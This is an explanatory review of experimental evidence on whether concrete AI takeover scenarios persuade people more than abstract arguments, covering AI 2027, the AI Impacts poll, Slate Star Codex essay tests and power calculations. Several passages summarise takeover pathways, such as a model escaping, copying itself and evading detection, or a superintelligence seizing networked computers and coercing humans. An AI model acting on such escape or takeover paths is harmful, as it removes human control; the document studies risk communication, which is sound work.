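# Do concrete AI takeover scenarios persuade people? The experimental evidence

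## What would show that a concrete scenario persuades?

An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems come to overpower or displace human control. People who fear that outcome also make an abstract argument, which names no particular chain of events. They reason that a system would be hard to stop if it were more capable than its makers and had aims they had never managed to check. Sceptics often respond by asking how, exactly, the disaster would happen, and many advocates conclude that a specific story would convince people where the general case does not. They may be right, but this is an assumption about how people change their minds, and experiments can test it.

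The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It contains no mechanism, no date and, strictly speaking, no argument, so its force comes from the people who signed it.

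Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a dated narrative, *AI 2027*. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models to speed up its own AI research. Chinese spies plan to steal the files that make up one of the models. By January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team said it aimed to predict accurately, not to urge action, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Even so, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario rather than the team's median forecast.

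A detailed story can never be more probable than the general claim it illustrates, because the general claim could also come true in other ways. A reader could finish *AI 2027*, think "it won't go like that", and still consider AI takeover more likely than they did before. A survey that asked only whether the story was believable would miss that persuasive effect.

In September 2026 the mainstream press took up the sceptics' question of how AI could kill everyone. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could do so by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the post at over 150 million views two days later. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked how AI would do it, "exactly", and gave two broad paths, in which humans either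 turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The article listed things a rogue system might do, such as copying itself or attacking infrastructure, but did not arrange them into a sequence. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, raised the same question for the American broadcaster NPR: "But could it happen? And if so, how?" On his blog, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objected that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. The warnings stayed general. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless they first get better at aligning its aims with human ones.

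Not everyone who asks for specifics wants a takeover story, and some ask as a polite way of rejecting the argument. Forlini called Coxon's post vague, but she wanted examples of misconduct at AI companies and something for regulators to act on. The Chicago columnist Neil Steinberg did want a mechanism. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, he asked Google's Gemini for one, got four categories of catastrophe, and pleaded "doom fatigue". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, disputes the whole framing, which he regards as a story imposed by the AI industry, and a more specific pathway seems unlikely to persuade him.

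Advocates disagree too. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, launched a video advertisement about extinction. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never explains why superintelligence would threaten anyone. Another user replied that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Neither cited a test of the video.

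### Four things people call "concrete"

This question is hard to answer partly because writers on AI risk use "concrete" for at least four properties of a message, and a message can have any of them without the others.

One way a scenario can be concrete is by specifying a causal pathway, in which a particular system gains a particular ability that lets it take a particular step. *AI 2027* says that very few people had tried to set out any plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that it was written to supply "much needed concrete detail" of this kind. Such a pathway is the most direct answer to the sceptics' question.

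A vivid victim can also make a message concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a write-up of a study that Tabi Ward led as her honours thesis, covers short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons, but none about takeover. Each story came in two versions, one of which focused on a single victim. The write-up describes identifiable victims as a particular difficulty for existential risks, which could affect billions of people at once.

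In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use "concrete" to mean nearly the opposite of a takeover scenario. They argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and they contrast these messages with everyday harms. By that usage, *AI 2027* is not concrete, despite its dates and server counts.

Finally, telling a story is different from specifying a pathway to takeover. A numbered list of steps can specify a pathway without being a story, and a novel about one family in an AI catastrophe can be gripping even if it never explains how the machines won. On the Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, regretted how few people think about superintelligence through "the medium of actual concrete stories", a phrase that combines the two.

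A finding about one property of a concrete scenario is weak evidence about another. Suppose a story about a woman whose face appears in a deepfake raises readers' concern. Concluding that a takeover scenario would raise their P(doom), their stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, requires assuming that the result carries over from a familiar harm to an unprecedented one, from a sympathetic victim to a chain of technical events, and from worry to probability. Each assumption might hold, but the deepfake study tests none of them. *AI 2027*, by contrast, combines a pathway to takeover with story form, so even if somebody showed that it changes minds, nobody could tell which of the two was responsible.

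### Likelihood, concern and policy support

Researchers mostly measure persuasion through three outcomes. Perceived likelihood is how probable people think the harm is, usually expressed in this debate as P(doom). Concern is how much the harm worries them, and policy support is which government measures they back.

How likely people think a takeover is, how much they worry about it and which policies they support may not change together. A reader might raise her P(doom) from 2% to 10% after a takeover scenario but worry no more than before, because she sees nothing she could do about it. She might also oppose a pause in AI development because she expects rival countries to carry on. Someone else might put the risk at 1% and still want strict safety testing, for much the same reason that he insures his house. An experiment that measured only perceived likelihood would count the reader as persuaded,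 and would not show that the second person already supported safety testing.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people in the United States a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and severe societal harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI, the item closest to takeover, were inconclusive and supported neither a change nor the absence of one. Vivid messages can also stir readers' emotions without increasing their behavioral engagement, as happened in a climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026).

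The wording of the likelihood question matters because people mean different things by P(doom). Axios noted that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two surveys can therefore report different numbers from people who agree with each other. Within a single study, the before and after questions should use the same definition, or the change in answers means little.

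### Ruling out other explanations

Asking people the same question before and after they see a message, which researchers call a pre-post design, can show that their answers changed, but it is much harder to tell why. Kestin and Soares (2026) used this design in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They gave identical surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and matched the answers of 89 attendees. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions from the audience. Any of these could have changed people's answers, as could having to think about the question twice.

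People may also change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. That is easy to guess after an evening about a book with that title.

Pre-post comparisons can also mislead when the questions change between the two surveys. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different items before and after the reading for both safety testing and loss of control, and did not vary which set came first. If the later items on safety testing happened to draw gloomier answers, readers would appear persuaded even if their views had not changed. The question about AI's overall effect on society does not have this problem, and the evidence of change was strongest there.

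A randomised experiment deals with most of this. The researcher assigns people to different messages by chance, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, even things nobody thought to measure. If the groups then answer differently, the messages are the likely cause. The method of assignment can be simple. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a test on the blog Slate Star Codex, used the last digit of each reader's birth date to assign them one of five essays. This works because the digit is unrelated to readers' opinions of AI.

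A randomised experiment measures a scenario's effect relative to a comparison group. A control group that gets no message shows what would have happened anyway. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes such a design, with 1,200 Americans split between a control group and three articles about AI risk. If the scenario readers end up more worried than the control group, the scenario worked better than no message, but not necessarily better than an argument. To test that, some people must read an argument that matches the scenario in length, source, style and severity of outcome. Otherwise, differences in those features could explain the result. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did some of this matching with news headlines by having ChatGPT rewrite all of them in the style of the New York Times.

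Comparing two messages also reduces demand effects, which randomisation alone does not remove. When the control group reads nothing, only the people who read a frightening article can guess its purpose. If both groups read a warning about AI, both can make the same guess, and much of the distortion cancels out.

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they cannot later present whichever outcome happened to change as the one they had in mind. Chance findings can still occur. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses over three studies. If all 69 effects were truly zero, tests at the usual 5% level would still be expected to produce three or four "significant" results. Because the list is public, readers can at least see how many hypotheses there were.

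### How many people it takes

Many tests of AI risk messages are small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. There is a simple rule for how small an effect a study can pick up. For two groups of n people each, the smallest reliably detectable difference is

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The SD allows comparisons between studies that used different scales.

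The difference between two group averages varies by chance, and the typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is √(2/n) SDs. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short half the time. To reach significance in 80% of studies, the conventional target for statistical power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8.

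The right-hand column below assumes that answers to a P(doom) question have an SD of 25 percentage points. That figure is only an illustration.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference | In P(doom) points, if the SD is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.59 SD | about 15 |
| 300 | 0.23 SD | about 6 |
| 725 | 0.15 SD | about 4 |
| 1,568 | 0.10 SD | 2.5 |

The informal poll behind AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* spread 500 people over eleven arguments, or roughly 45 per group. The four-way study of 1,200 Americans had 300 per group if the groups were equal. The Slate Star Codex test, with 3,000 readers and five essays, was roughly on the scale of the 725 row.

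Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. This makes it hard to compare scenarios with arguments, because the gap between two persuasive messages will usually be smaller than the gap between either message and no message. If an argument moved people by 0.2 SD and a scenario by 0.3, an experiment would need about 1,568 people in each group to find the difference reliably. Researchers need fewer people if they also ask the question beforehand and adjust for each person's first answer. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the same number of people can detect a difference about 40% smaller.

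Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 45 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.41 SD to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, any significant result from a study of that size will exaggerate it at least fourfold.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either an abstract argument or a matched takeover scenario. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI researchers and professionals. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings: an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the alignment problem, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, or a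 WIRED article that mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI. Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Field found no statistically significant differences between the readings. Concern rose slightly overall, and respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. That rating may not count against the scenario format, because Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI and an audience of AI researchers might have preferred his excerpt whatever form it took. It is also unclear how well the Aschenbrenner text represented scenarios. When asked what they found implausible in their reading, some respondents criticized naive extrapolation from trend lines, which sounds like an objection to an argument rather than a scenario.

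The study was too small to show much either way. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text if dropout was even. By the formula above, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 SD or more, roughly a full point on Field's five-point scale. Adjusting for the earlier answers might bring that down to half an SD, still a large shift to expect from less than five minutes of reading. Field takes the similar responses to such contrasting texts as support for the idea that experts' worldviews resist change. That may be true, but a study of this size would probably have produced the same result if the scenario had been moderately more or less persuasive than the argument.

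## How far do short abstract arguments move people's estimates?

It helps to know how much an abstract argument persuades people by itself before asking whether a scenario persuades them more. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried short arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans for AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. They had been writing up the arguments for the group's wiki and wanted to know whether the ones they found least compelling would also fail with the public. The results confused them, so they ran four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. They fairly describe the poll as "small and scrappy", but its oddities are worth examining because a proper test of takeover scenarios would run into most of them.

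Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or "substantially" disempower humanity. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range. Each participant then read one of eleven arguments (ten real ones and a control about AI and music). They reported whether they understood it, wrote what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

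### What the arguments contain

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives each argument as a chain of two to four steps. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better, so another "species" with better abilities than ours would dominate us in the same way. The conclusion is that AI will dominate humans, because it will in effect be such a species.

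"Competent non-aligned agents" is closer to the usual case for takeover. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", in AI Impacts' words, and AIs with the wrong goals will then control most of the future. A sceptic who asks exactly how an AI would take over is asking how competence leads to power, the step covered by the words "and so". A takeover scenario is largely an attempt to fill in that step.

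The "human non-alignment" argument is that AI may give people far more power, and that people who agree about good outcomes today might then choose futures that others would find catastrophic. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* illustrates this with a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on present-day policy. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each could see the other two futures as a terrible loss.

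### A small average rise

Before reading anything, participants in the AI Impacts poll gave an average P(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. After they read one of the real arguments, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Most people (65%) gave the same answer both times, while 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

Of the 500 people, that means roughly 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of these people had picked a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore only modest evidence that the arguments raised more people's estimates than they lowered.

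The starting estimates were also surprisingly high, with half the participants putting the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about one in nine or more before they saw any argument. One commenter on the AI Impacts post doubted that participants meant it, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected such odds. People may have made up a number on the spot, and "substantially disempowered" could cover many things short of catastrophe. The wording was the same before and after the arguments, so it does not explain the rise, but a 1.3-point change in such tentative estimates is hard to interpret.

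A small shift after a few lines of text is unsurprising, because much longer efforts have also moved people little. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Unlike these participants, most members of the public have not thought hard about the question and have no views to defend, so they might be easier to persuade.

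### Can the poll rank the arguments?

In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments that raised P(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: "human non-alignment", "catastrophic tools" (AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them) and "loss of control via speed" (events move too fast for humans to make real choices). Arguments about AI as a hostile or superior newcomer ranked lower, including "second species", "competent non-aligned agents" and "loss of control via inferiority" (people hand over most decisions to AI because AI makes better ones). The argument from expert opinion came last.

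The arguments closest to a takeover story did worse than the ones about human misuse and haste, which is awkward for advocates if this ranking is right. But each argument had only about 45 readers. If answers have an SD of 25 points, two arguments would have to differ by about 15 points for the gap to show up reliably.

Adjusting for people's first answers helps a good deal in detecting small differences. The SD in the formula for detectable differences is the SD of the residual, which is the variation left after accounting for what the researchers already know (World Bank, *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*). Somebody who began at 60% will probably finish near 60%, so most of the spread in final answers was there from the start. If first and second answers have a correlation of r, the residual SD is √(1 − r²) times the ordinary one. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found in *Increasing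 Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that asking a question beforehand made estimates more precise without biasing them. Researchers used to worry that it would distort the effect of the message.

The table below gives the smallest difference in P(doom) that the main round could reliably detect, again assuming an SD of 25 points. The last column compares the pooled readers of all ten real arguments with the readers of the control.

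| Correlation between first and second answers | One argument against another (45 v 45) | All real arguments against the control (455 v 45) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer ignored | 14.8 points | 10.9 points |
| 0.8 | 8.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.95 | 4.6 points | 3.4 points |

A correlation of 0.95 is possible, given how many people repeated their answer. Even with that correlation, the detectable differences are well above the average rise of 1.3 points. Under the same generous assumption, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 4 points between the highest and lowest results for eleven equally persuasive arguments.

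Grace and Young had their own opinions about which arguments were weakest, and those arguments did roughly the worst, which is a little evidence that the ranking is not pure noise. The contrast between human processes and hostile newcomers is less secure, since they seem to have noticed it in the results.

### The argument about music

The AI Impacts poll included a control argument that opened with the same words as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but then argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument. It ranked third from the bottom at raising P(doom), still above two of the real arguments. All eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average for being compelling.

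Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But AI probably will contribute a lot to music, and participants asked how compelling the argument was could sensibly have rated it as a case for that conclusion. If so, the question measured how well they thought the argument supported that conclusion, not whether it made AI seem dangerous.

Individual answers were just as hard to interpret. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. Even if the people who rate an argument highly are usually the ones who raise their estimates, the highest-rated argument may not raise estimates the most. An advocate who asks a test audience whether each version of a scenario was convincing could easily miss the version that raises estimates most.

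Demand effects could also have contributed to the 1.3-point rise. The introductory sentence told every participant which way the argument was supposed to push them, including the control group, who then read about music. The 1.3 points are the change among readers of the real arguments, without subtracting the change in the control group.

### Why expert opinion did worst

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because advocates often appeal to expert opinion, as the Center for AI Safety did with its one-sentence statement. The reason is probably the probability it cites. In AI Impacts' wiki, the argument is that the median expert in several relevant groups often puts substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on extinction or similar disempowerment. The version in AI Impacts' list of ten gives the range as 0.4% to 5%.

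The experts' figure is alarming to somebody who starts at 1% but reassuring to somebody who starts at 24%, who can reasonably lower their estimate in response. More than half the participants started above 5%. One commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested that people first overstate their P(doom) and then move it towards the experts' figure.

This explanation fits the numbers, though nobody has tested it by giving one group the same argument without the figure. If it is correct, the result may show that people listen to experts, and it does not show that they distrust them. The 2023 statement gave no probability, so it could not have had this problem.

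### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

The way people entered their answers affected both their starting estimates and how often they changed them. In the AI Impacts poll, people with a slider changed their answers far more often, in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to land on the same number again without remembering it. Some of the recorded changes may therefore not reflect a change of opinion. These errors should roughly cancel out in the average, but they inflate the shares of people who went up and down.

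People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower starting estimates than people who typed a number. Young thinks, and Grace accepts, that buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Buttons also hide some changes and magnify others. A person whose estimate rises from 8% to 20% stays on the 5–25% button, so no change is recorded. To calculate averages, Grace and Young replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends). That turns 1–5% into about 2% and 5–25% into about 11%, so a person wavering between 5% and 6% can register a rise of 9 points. Grace and Young were surprised that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, since it should take a bigger shift to change a button.

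Other formats can make a much bigger difference than this. The organisers of the four-month forecasting tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them example odds that ranged from a coin toss to a newborn's chance of becoming US president. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers as much as the odds format did. Either way, a 1.3-point rise can be interpreted only on the scale used to measure it.

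### What happened when readers saw the objections

In the first round, participants tended to lower their P(doom) after reading an argument for AI risk, though they often called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young now attribute this to the counterarguments they had listed underneath. Of the 40 people in the AI Impacts poll who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In the second and fourth rounds, which left out the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

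The objections were short and sometimes funny. Against the second species argument, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Against the argument that AI will have large effects and is therefore risky, it cites the butterfly effect and concludes that "perhaps we should never leave the house". The objections came last, with no reply to them.

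A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would come up only about once in 80 tries with coin tosses, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The evidence that the counterarguments caused it is a bit weaker, because it comes from comparing separate rounds, which may have differed in other ways. But it agrees with older research on persuasion, which found that messages that raise objections without answering them are generally less persuasive than messages that leave them out, while messages that answer them are more persuasive. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would test whether the same is true here.

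Participants were responding to the objections as well as to the argument, so the result was not backlash. It does suggest that the small gain from a short argument may disappear once people hear objections. Scenarios are normally presented without objections, so comparing one with an argument that has counterarguments attached would give the scenario an unfair advantage.

### What this means for scenarios

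None of the ten arguments names a particular AI system, gives a date for a takeover or describes how one would unfold. The pictures and captions in AI Impacts' wiki compare humans surrounded by advanced AI to the child king Henry VI among his advisers, and people trying to keep up with events to a player losing at Tetris. These analogies make the arguments easier to picture but don't describe what the AI would do.

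A scenario could therefore persuade many more people than these arguments did, but the poll gives little reason to expect that it would. The 65% who did not change their estimates may have needed an explanation of how AI would take over. They may equally have been reading quickly for a small payment, or not wanted to revise a number they had given a minute earlier, in which case a scenario of the same length would not have changed their estimates either.

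The ranking, if it is real, supports two opposite predictions about concrete scenarios. Readers can easily imagine people abusing power or building a terrible weapon because people have done both. They have no such memory of software overpowering its makers, so a scenario might help them imagine it. But they may instead find hostile AI harder to believe in, and then a detailed scenario would give them more claims to doubt.

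A follow-up could settle some of this by randomly assigning people to read either the argument about competent non-aligned agents or a scenario of the same length that fills in the "and so". If the scenario raised P(doom) by 2.6 points, twice the average argument's 1.3, a reliable test would need about 565 people in each group, even with a correlation of 0.95 between first and second answers. Each group would be larger than the whole main round of Grace and Young's AI Impacts poll.

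## Do longer essays and videos persuade more, and does the effect last?

A few lines of text may be too little to change anyone's mind about human extinction. Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, tested full-length essays in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (September 2016). He had been writing an essay about AI risk and wanted to check whether somebody else's was better before promoting his own. He invited his blog's readers to read one essay and answer questions about it. They could stop whenever they liked, because he considered holding a reader's attention part of being persuasive.

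By one commenter's count, 3,627 people responded. Each was assigned an essay by the last digit of their birth date. Four of the essays argued that AI is dangerous: Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a draft of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" and Michael Cohen's "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". The control group read an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who wrote their essay. Of the readers, 70% finished their essay and another 22% got at least halfway.

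### Half a point out of ten

Alexander chose his main question in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" About half the participants answered it both before and after reading. On average, concern rose by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read one of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than Carroll's readers, but concern did not differ significantly among readers of the four AI essays.

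If answers to that question have an SD of 2.5 points, which is a guess, half a point is 0.2 SD. If P(doom) has an SD of 25 points, the 1.3-point rise in AI Impacts' poll is about 0.05 SD. On those assumptions, the essays moved people about four times as far as the short arguments did. But the figure for the essays measures concern, while the figure for the short arguments measures perceived likelihood, and neither is adjusted for changes in a control group.

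That subtraction could matter a lot. A commenter on *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* calculated from the data, without explaining the method, that 62% to 64% of each AI essay's readers moved in the essay's direction, as did 50% of the control group. If the figures are right, roughly four-fifths of the upward moves among people who read an AI essay would have happened anyway. The control group read Carroll, which is unlikely to have persuaded half of them that AI is dangerous, so answering questions about AI twice was probably enough to shift many of them.

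Demand effects may have widened the gap between the groups. Another commenter suspected that fans of the blog were being polite to its author. Alexander had given half the sample no first survey, so that they would have no earlier number to raise, and their results were much the same. But as the commenter replied, people can feel pressure to agree with an essay without remembering an earlier answer. One control reader found it obvious that he had the placebo and repeated his earlier answers as best he could remember. Another thought Carroll's essay had, if anything, made human-level AI seem less likely to her. Others in the control group never guessed that they had the placebo, and Alexander kept getting comments from people who couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI risk.

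### Which steps did readers doubt?

The survey also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
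| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the changes were statistically significant except the one that was zero. Alexander thought the weak points in the argument were the claims that human-level AI will arrive this century and that superintelligence will follow within a year. He pointed out that the case for worrying does not strictly require either claim.

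The last row covers the sceptics' question of how exactly an AI would take over. These readers rated that step at 6.8 before they read anything, so a story about how the machines win would have explained something many of them already largely accepted. They were less sure that the machines would be built. That may partly reflect the date, since in 2016 the *Superintelligence FAQ* could still say that no AI would pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. It may also reflect who reads Slate Star Codex. About 60% of participants said they knew the AI risk debate at least fairly well, and only 2% had never heard of it.

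These ratings can't be converted into a P(doom) because, as one commenter complained, a 1 could mean 14% or 0.01%. On the questions he checked, between 15% and 20% of people chose one of the two ends of the scale. Another commenter found four people who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI arriving, turning hostile and winning, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have been fatalists, or they may have noticed that the question about hostility assumed "no particular efforts to avert this" and trusted that someone would make those efforts.

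### Did the essays differ in concreteness?

The four AI essays had similar effects. That would be evidence that concreteness doesn't make essays more persuasive if only some of them had set out a detailed pathway to takeover, but the essays differed much less than that.

The published version of Alexander's FAQ, a long document, has one paragraph on how an AI could take over. A superintelligence with an internet connection writes a virus that infects all the world's computers and fills their empty memory with partial copies of itself. Networked together, the parts become full copies, and the AI controls all the computers, including the ones that target nuclear weapons. It can then force humans to bargain and demand enough resources to build its own industrial base. Most of the FAQ argues by analogy (humans dominate lions, though lions are stronger) or answers objections.

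The FAQ is more specific about how an AI might improve itself. It describes an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days and gets 10% faster with each one. Starting on 1 January, the AI would be making one breakthrough a day by 20 March and one a second by late on 29 March. If that kind of detail persuades, the FAQ's readers should have become especially willing to believe in a jump to superintelligence within a year. Alexander found little evidence that any essay did better than the others on any step, which surprised him because the essays emphasised different steps. He suspected that people who became more worried in general had raised all their ratings, but the data were too noisy to tell.

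Urban's essay is harder to classify because it has two parts. The part Alexander named uses historical analogies to argue that AI progress will speed up and that a human-level system could rapidly improve itself. The series, Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, also includes a story to illustrate what worries the experts. In it, a 15-person startup called Robotica builds Turry, a simple AI that writes handwritten notes, and has her practise the same friendly customer message repeatedly. Participants who read only the part Alexander named may not have read this story.

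Cantor's essay included a parable about an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. The parable was apparently meant to show that a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal, not how it would take over. Cohen's title names extinction as the outcome, but readers' comments on his essay were about its tone and didn't mention how extinction would happen. So the experiment compared four arguments, at least two of which contained a small piece of a scenario.

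The experiment was also too small to detect a modest advantage for one essay, despite its thousands of participants. With 725 readers per essay, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.15 SD, or about 0.37 points if the SD is 2.5. The average rise was only 0.5 points, so even if one essay had been 50% more persuasive than the others, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

The essays differed in other ways that could have hidden an effect of concreteness. Cantor said his was about a fifth as long as the others. One reader gave up on it when it wrongly described what she was thinking. Another was appalled by Urban's graphs of "human progress", which had no units. A vivid pathway in one essay could have persuaded as many readers as the essay's style put off.

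Cantor's essay was much shorter than the others, but its readers ended up nearly as concerned as everyone else, at least on the day they read it. One commenter thought that the content had hardly mattered and that reading about AI risk had simply brought the subject to mind. If so, a takeover scenario should work about as well as an argument, and a short text about as well as a long one, provided that people notice what the text is about. Alexander's experiment cannot rule this out. A better control group would have read something about AI that neither argued for worrying nor gave a reason to relax.

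### A month later

Most persuasion studies measure opinions within minutes of the message. Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, surveyed his participants again four weeks later, this time with nothing to read. The essays' effect was then about two-thirds of its original size, and all four AI essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the control group. In a reply to a commenter, Alexander said that scores rose by an average of 0.5 points and then fell by 0.2.

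Only 2,347 people took the second survey; 35% had dropped out. A commenter on *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* wondered whether the essays looked more persuasive than they were because people who disliked the subject had stayed away. Alexander answered that the rise had happened within a single sitting, before anyone could drop out. That is a good defence of the initial rise, but not of the finding that two-thirds of it lasted, since people whose worry had faded may well have been less likely to return. Even on the harsh assumption that everyone who dropped out had gained as much as the others on the day and then lost all of it, about 43% of the original effect would have remained across the whole sample after a month.

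The follow-up had its own problems. Its form at first had no option for people with birth dates ending in 8, who made up half of the control group, and some of them may not have come back after Alexander fixed it. Participants also knew whose survey it was, and many knew which essay they had read. If politeness to Alexander raised their answers in September, it could have done so again in October. He hoped to survey people again after a year, when they could still be grouped by birth date but might have forgotten their essay. Two commenters replied that they expected to remember theirs.

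Cantor's readers lost more of the concern they had gained than the other groups did. Alexander attributed this to noise, which is reasonable given that only about 470 people remained per essay if dropout was even. He then suggested, half seriously, that people might as well send their friends Urban's essay, because the effect of Cantor's had faded, Cohen's had repelled some readers, and his own had produced disproportionately few increases of three points or more. He admitted that this risked overinterpreting noise, and these differences don't establish a ranking of the essays.

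### News items and videos

Alexia Georgiadis found a much larger rise in perceived likelihood with news items and videos. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the Existential Risk Observatory summarises the 2023 paper she wrote for it. The Observatory tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity. Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

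That 6.8-point rise is about five times the one in AI Impacts' poll. Some of the difference may be real, since participants saw Elon Musk's warnings or a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's rather than a few anonymous lines. They also started lower, at 13.5% against 24%, which left them more room to move up. But there was no control group, and people who have just watched a segment titled "A.I. could be end of human race" can tell how they are expected to change their answer. If half of Alexander's control group did move up after an essay about simulations, much of Georgiadis's 6.8-point rise could have nothing to do with the items she tested.

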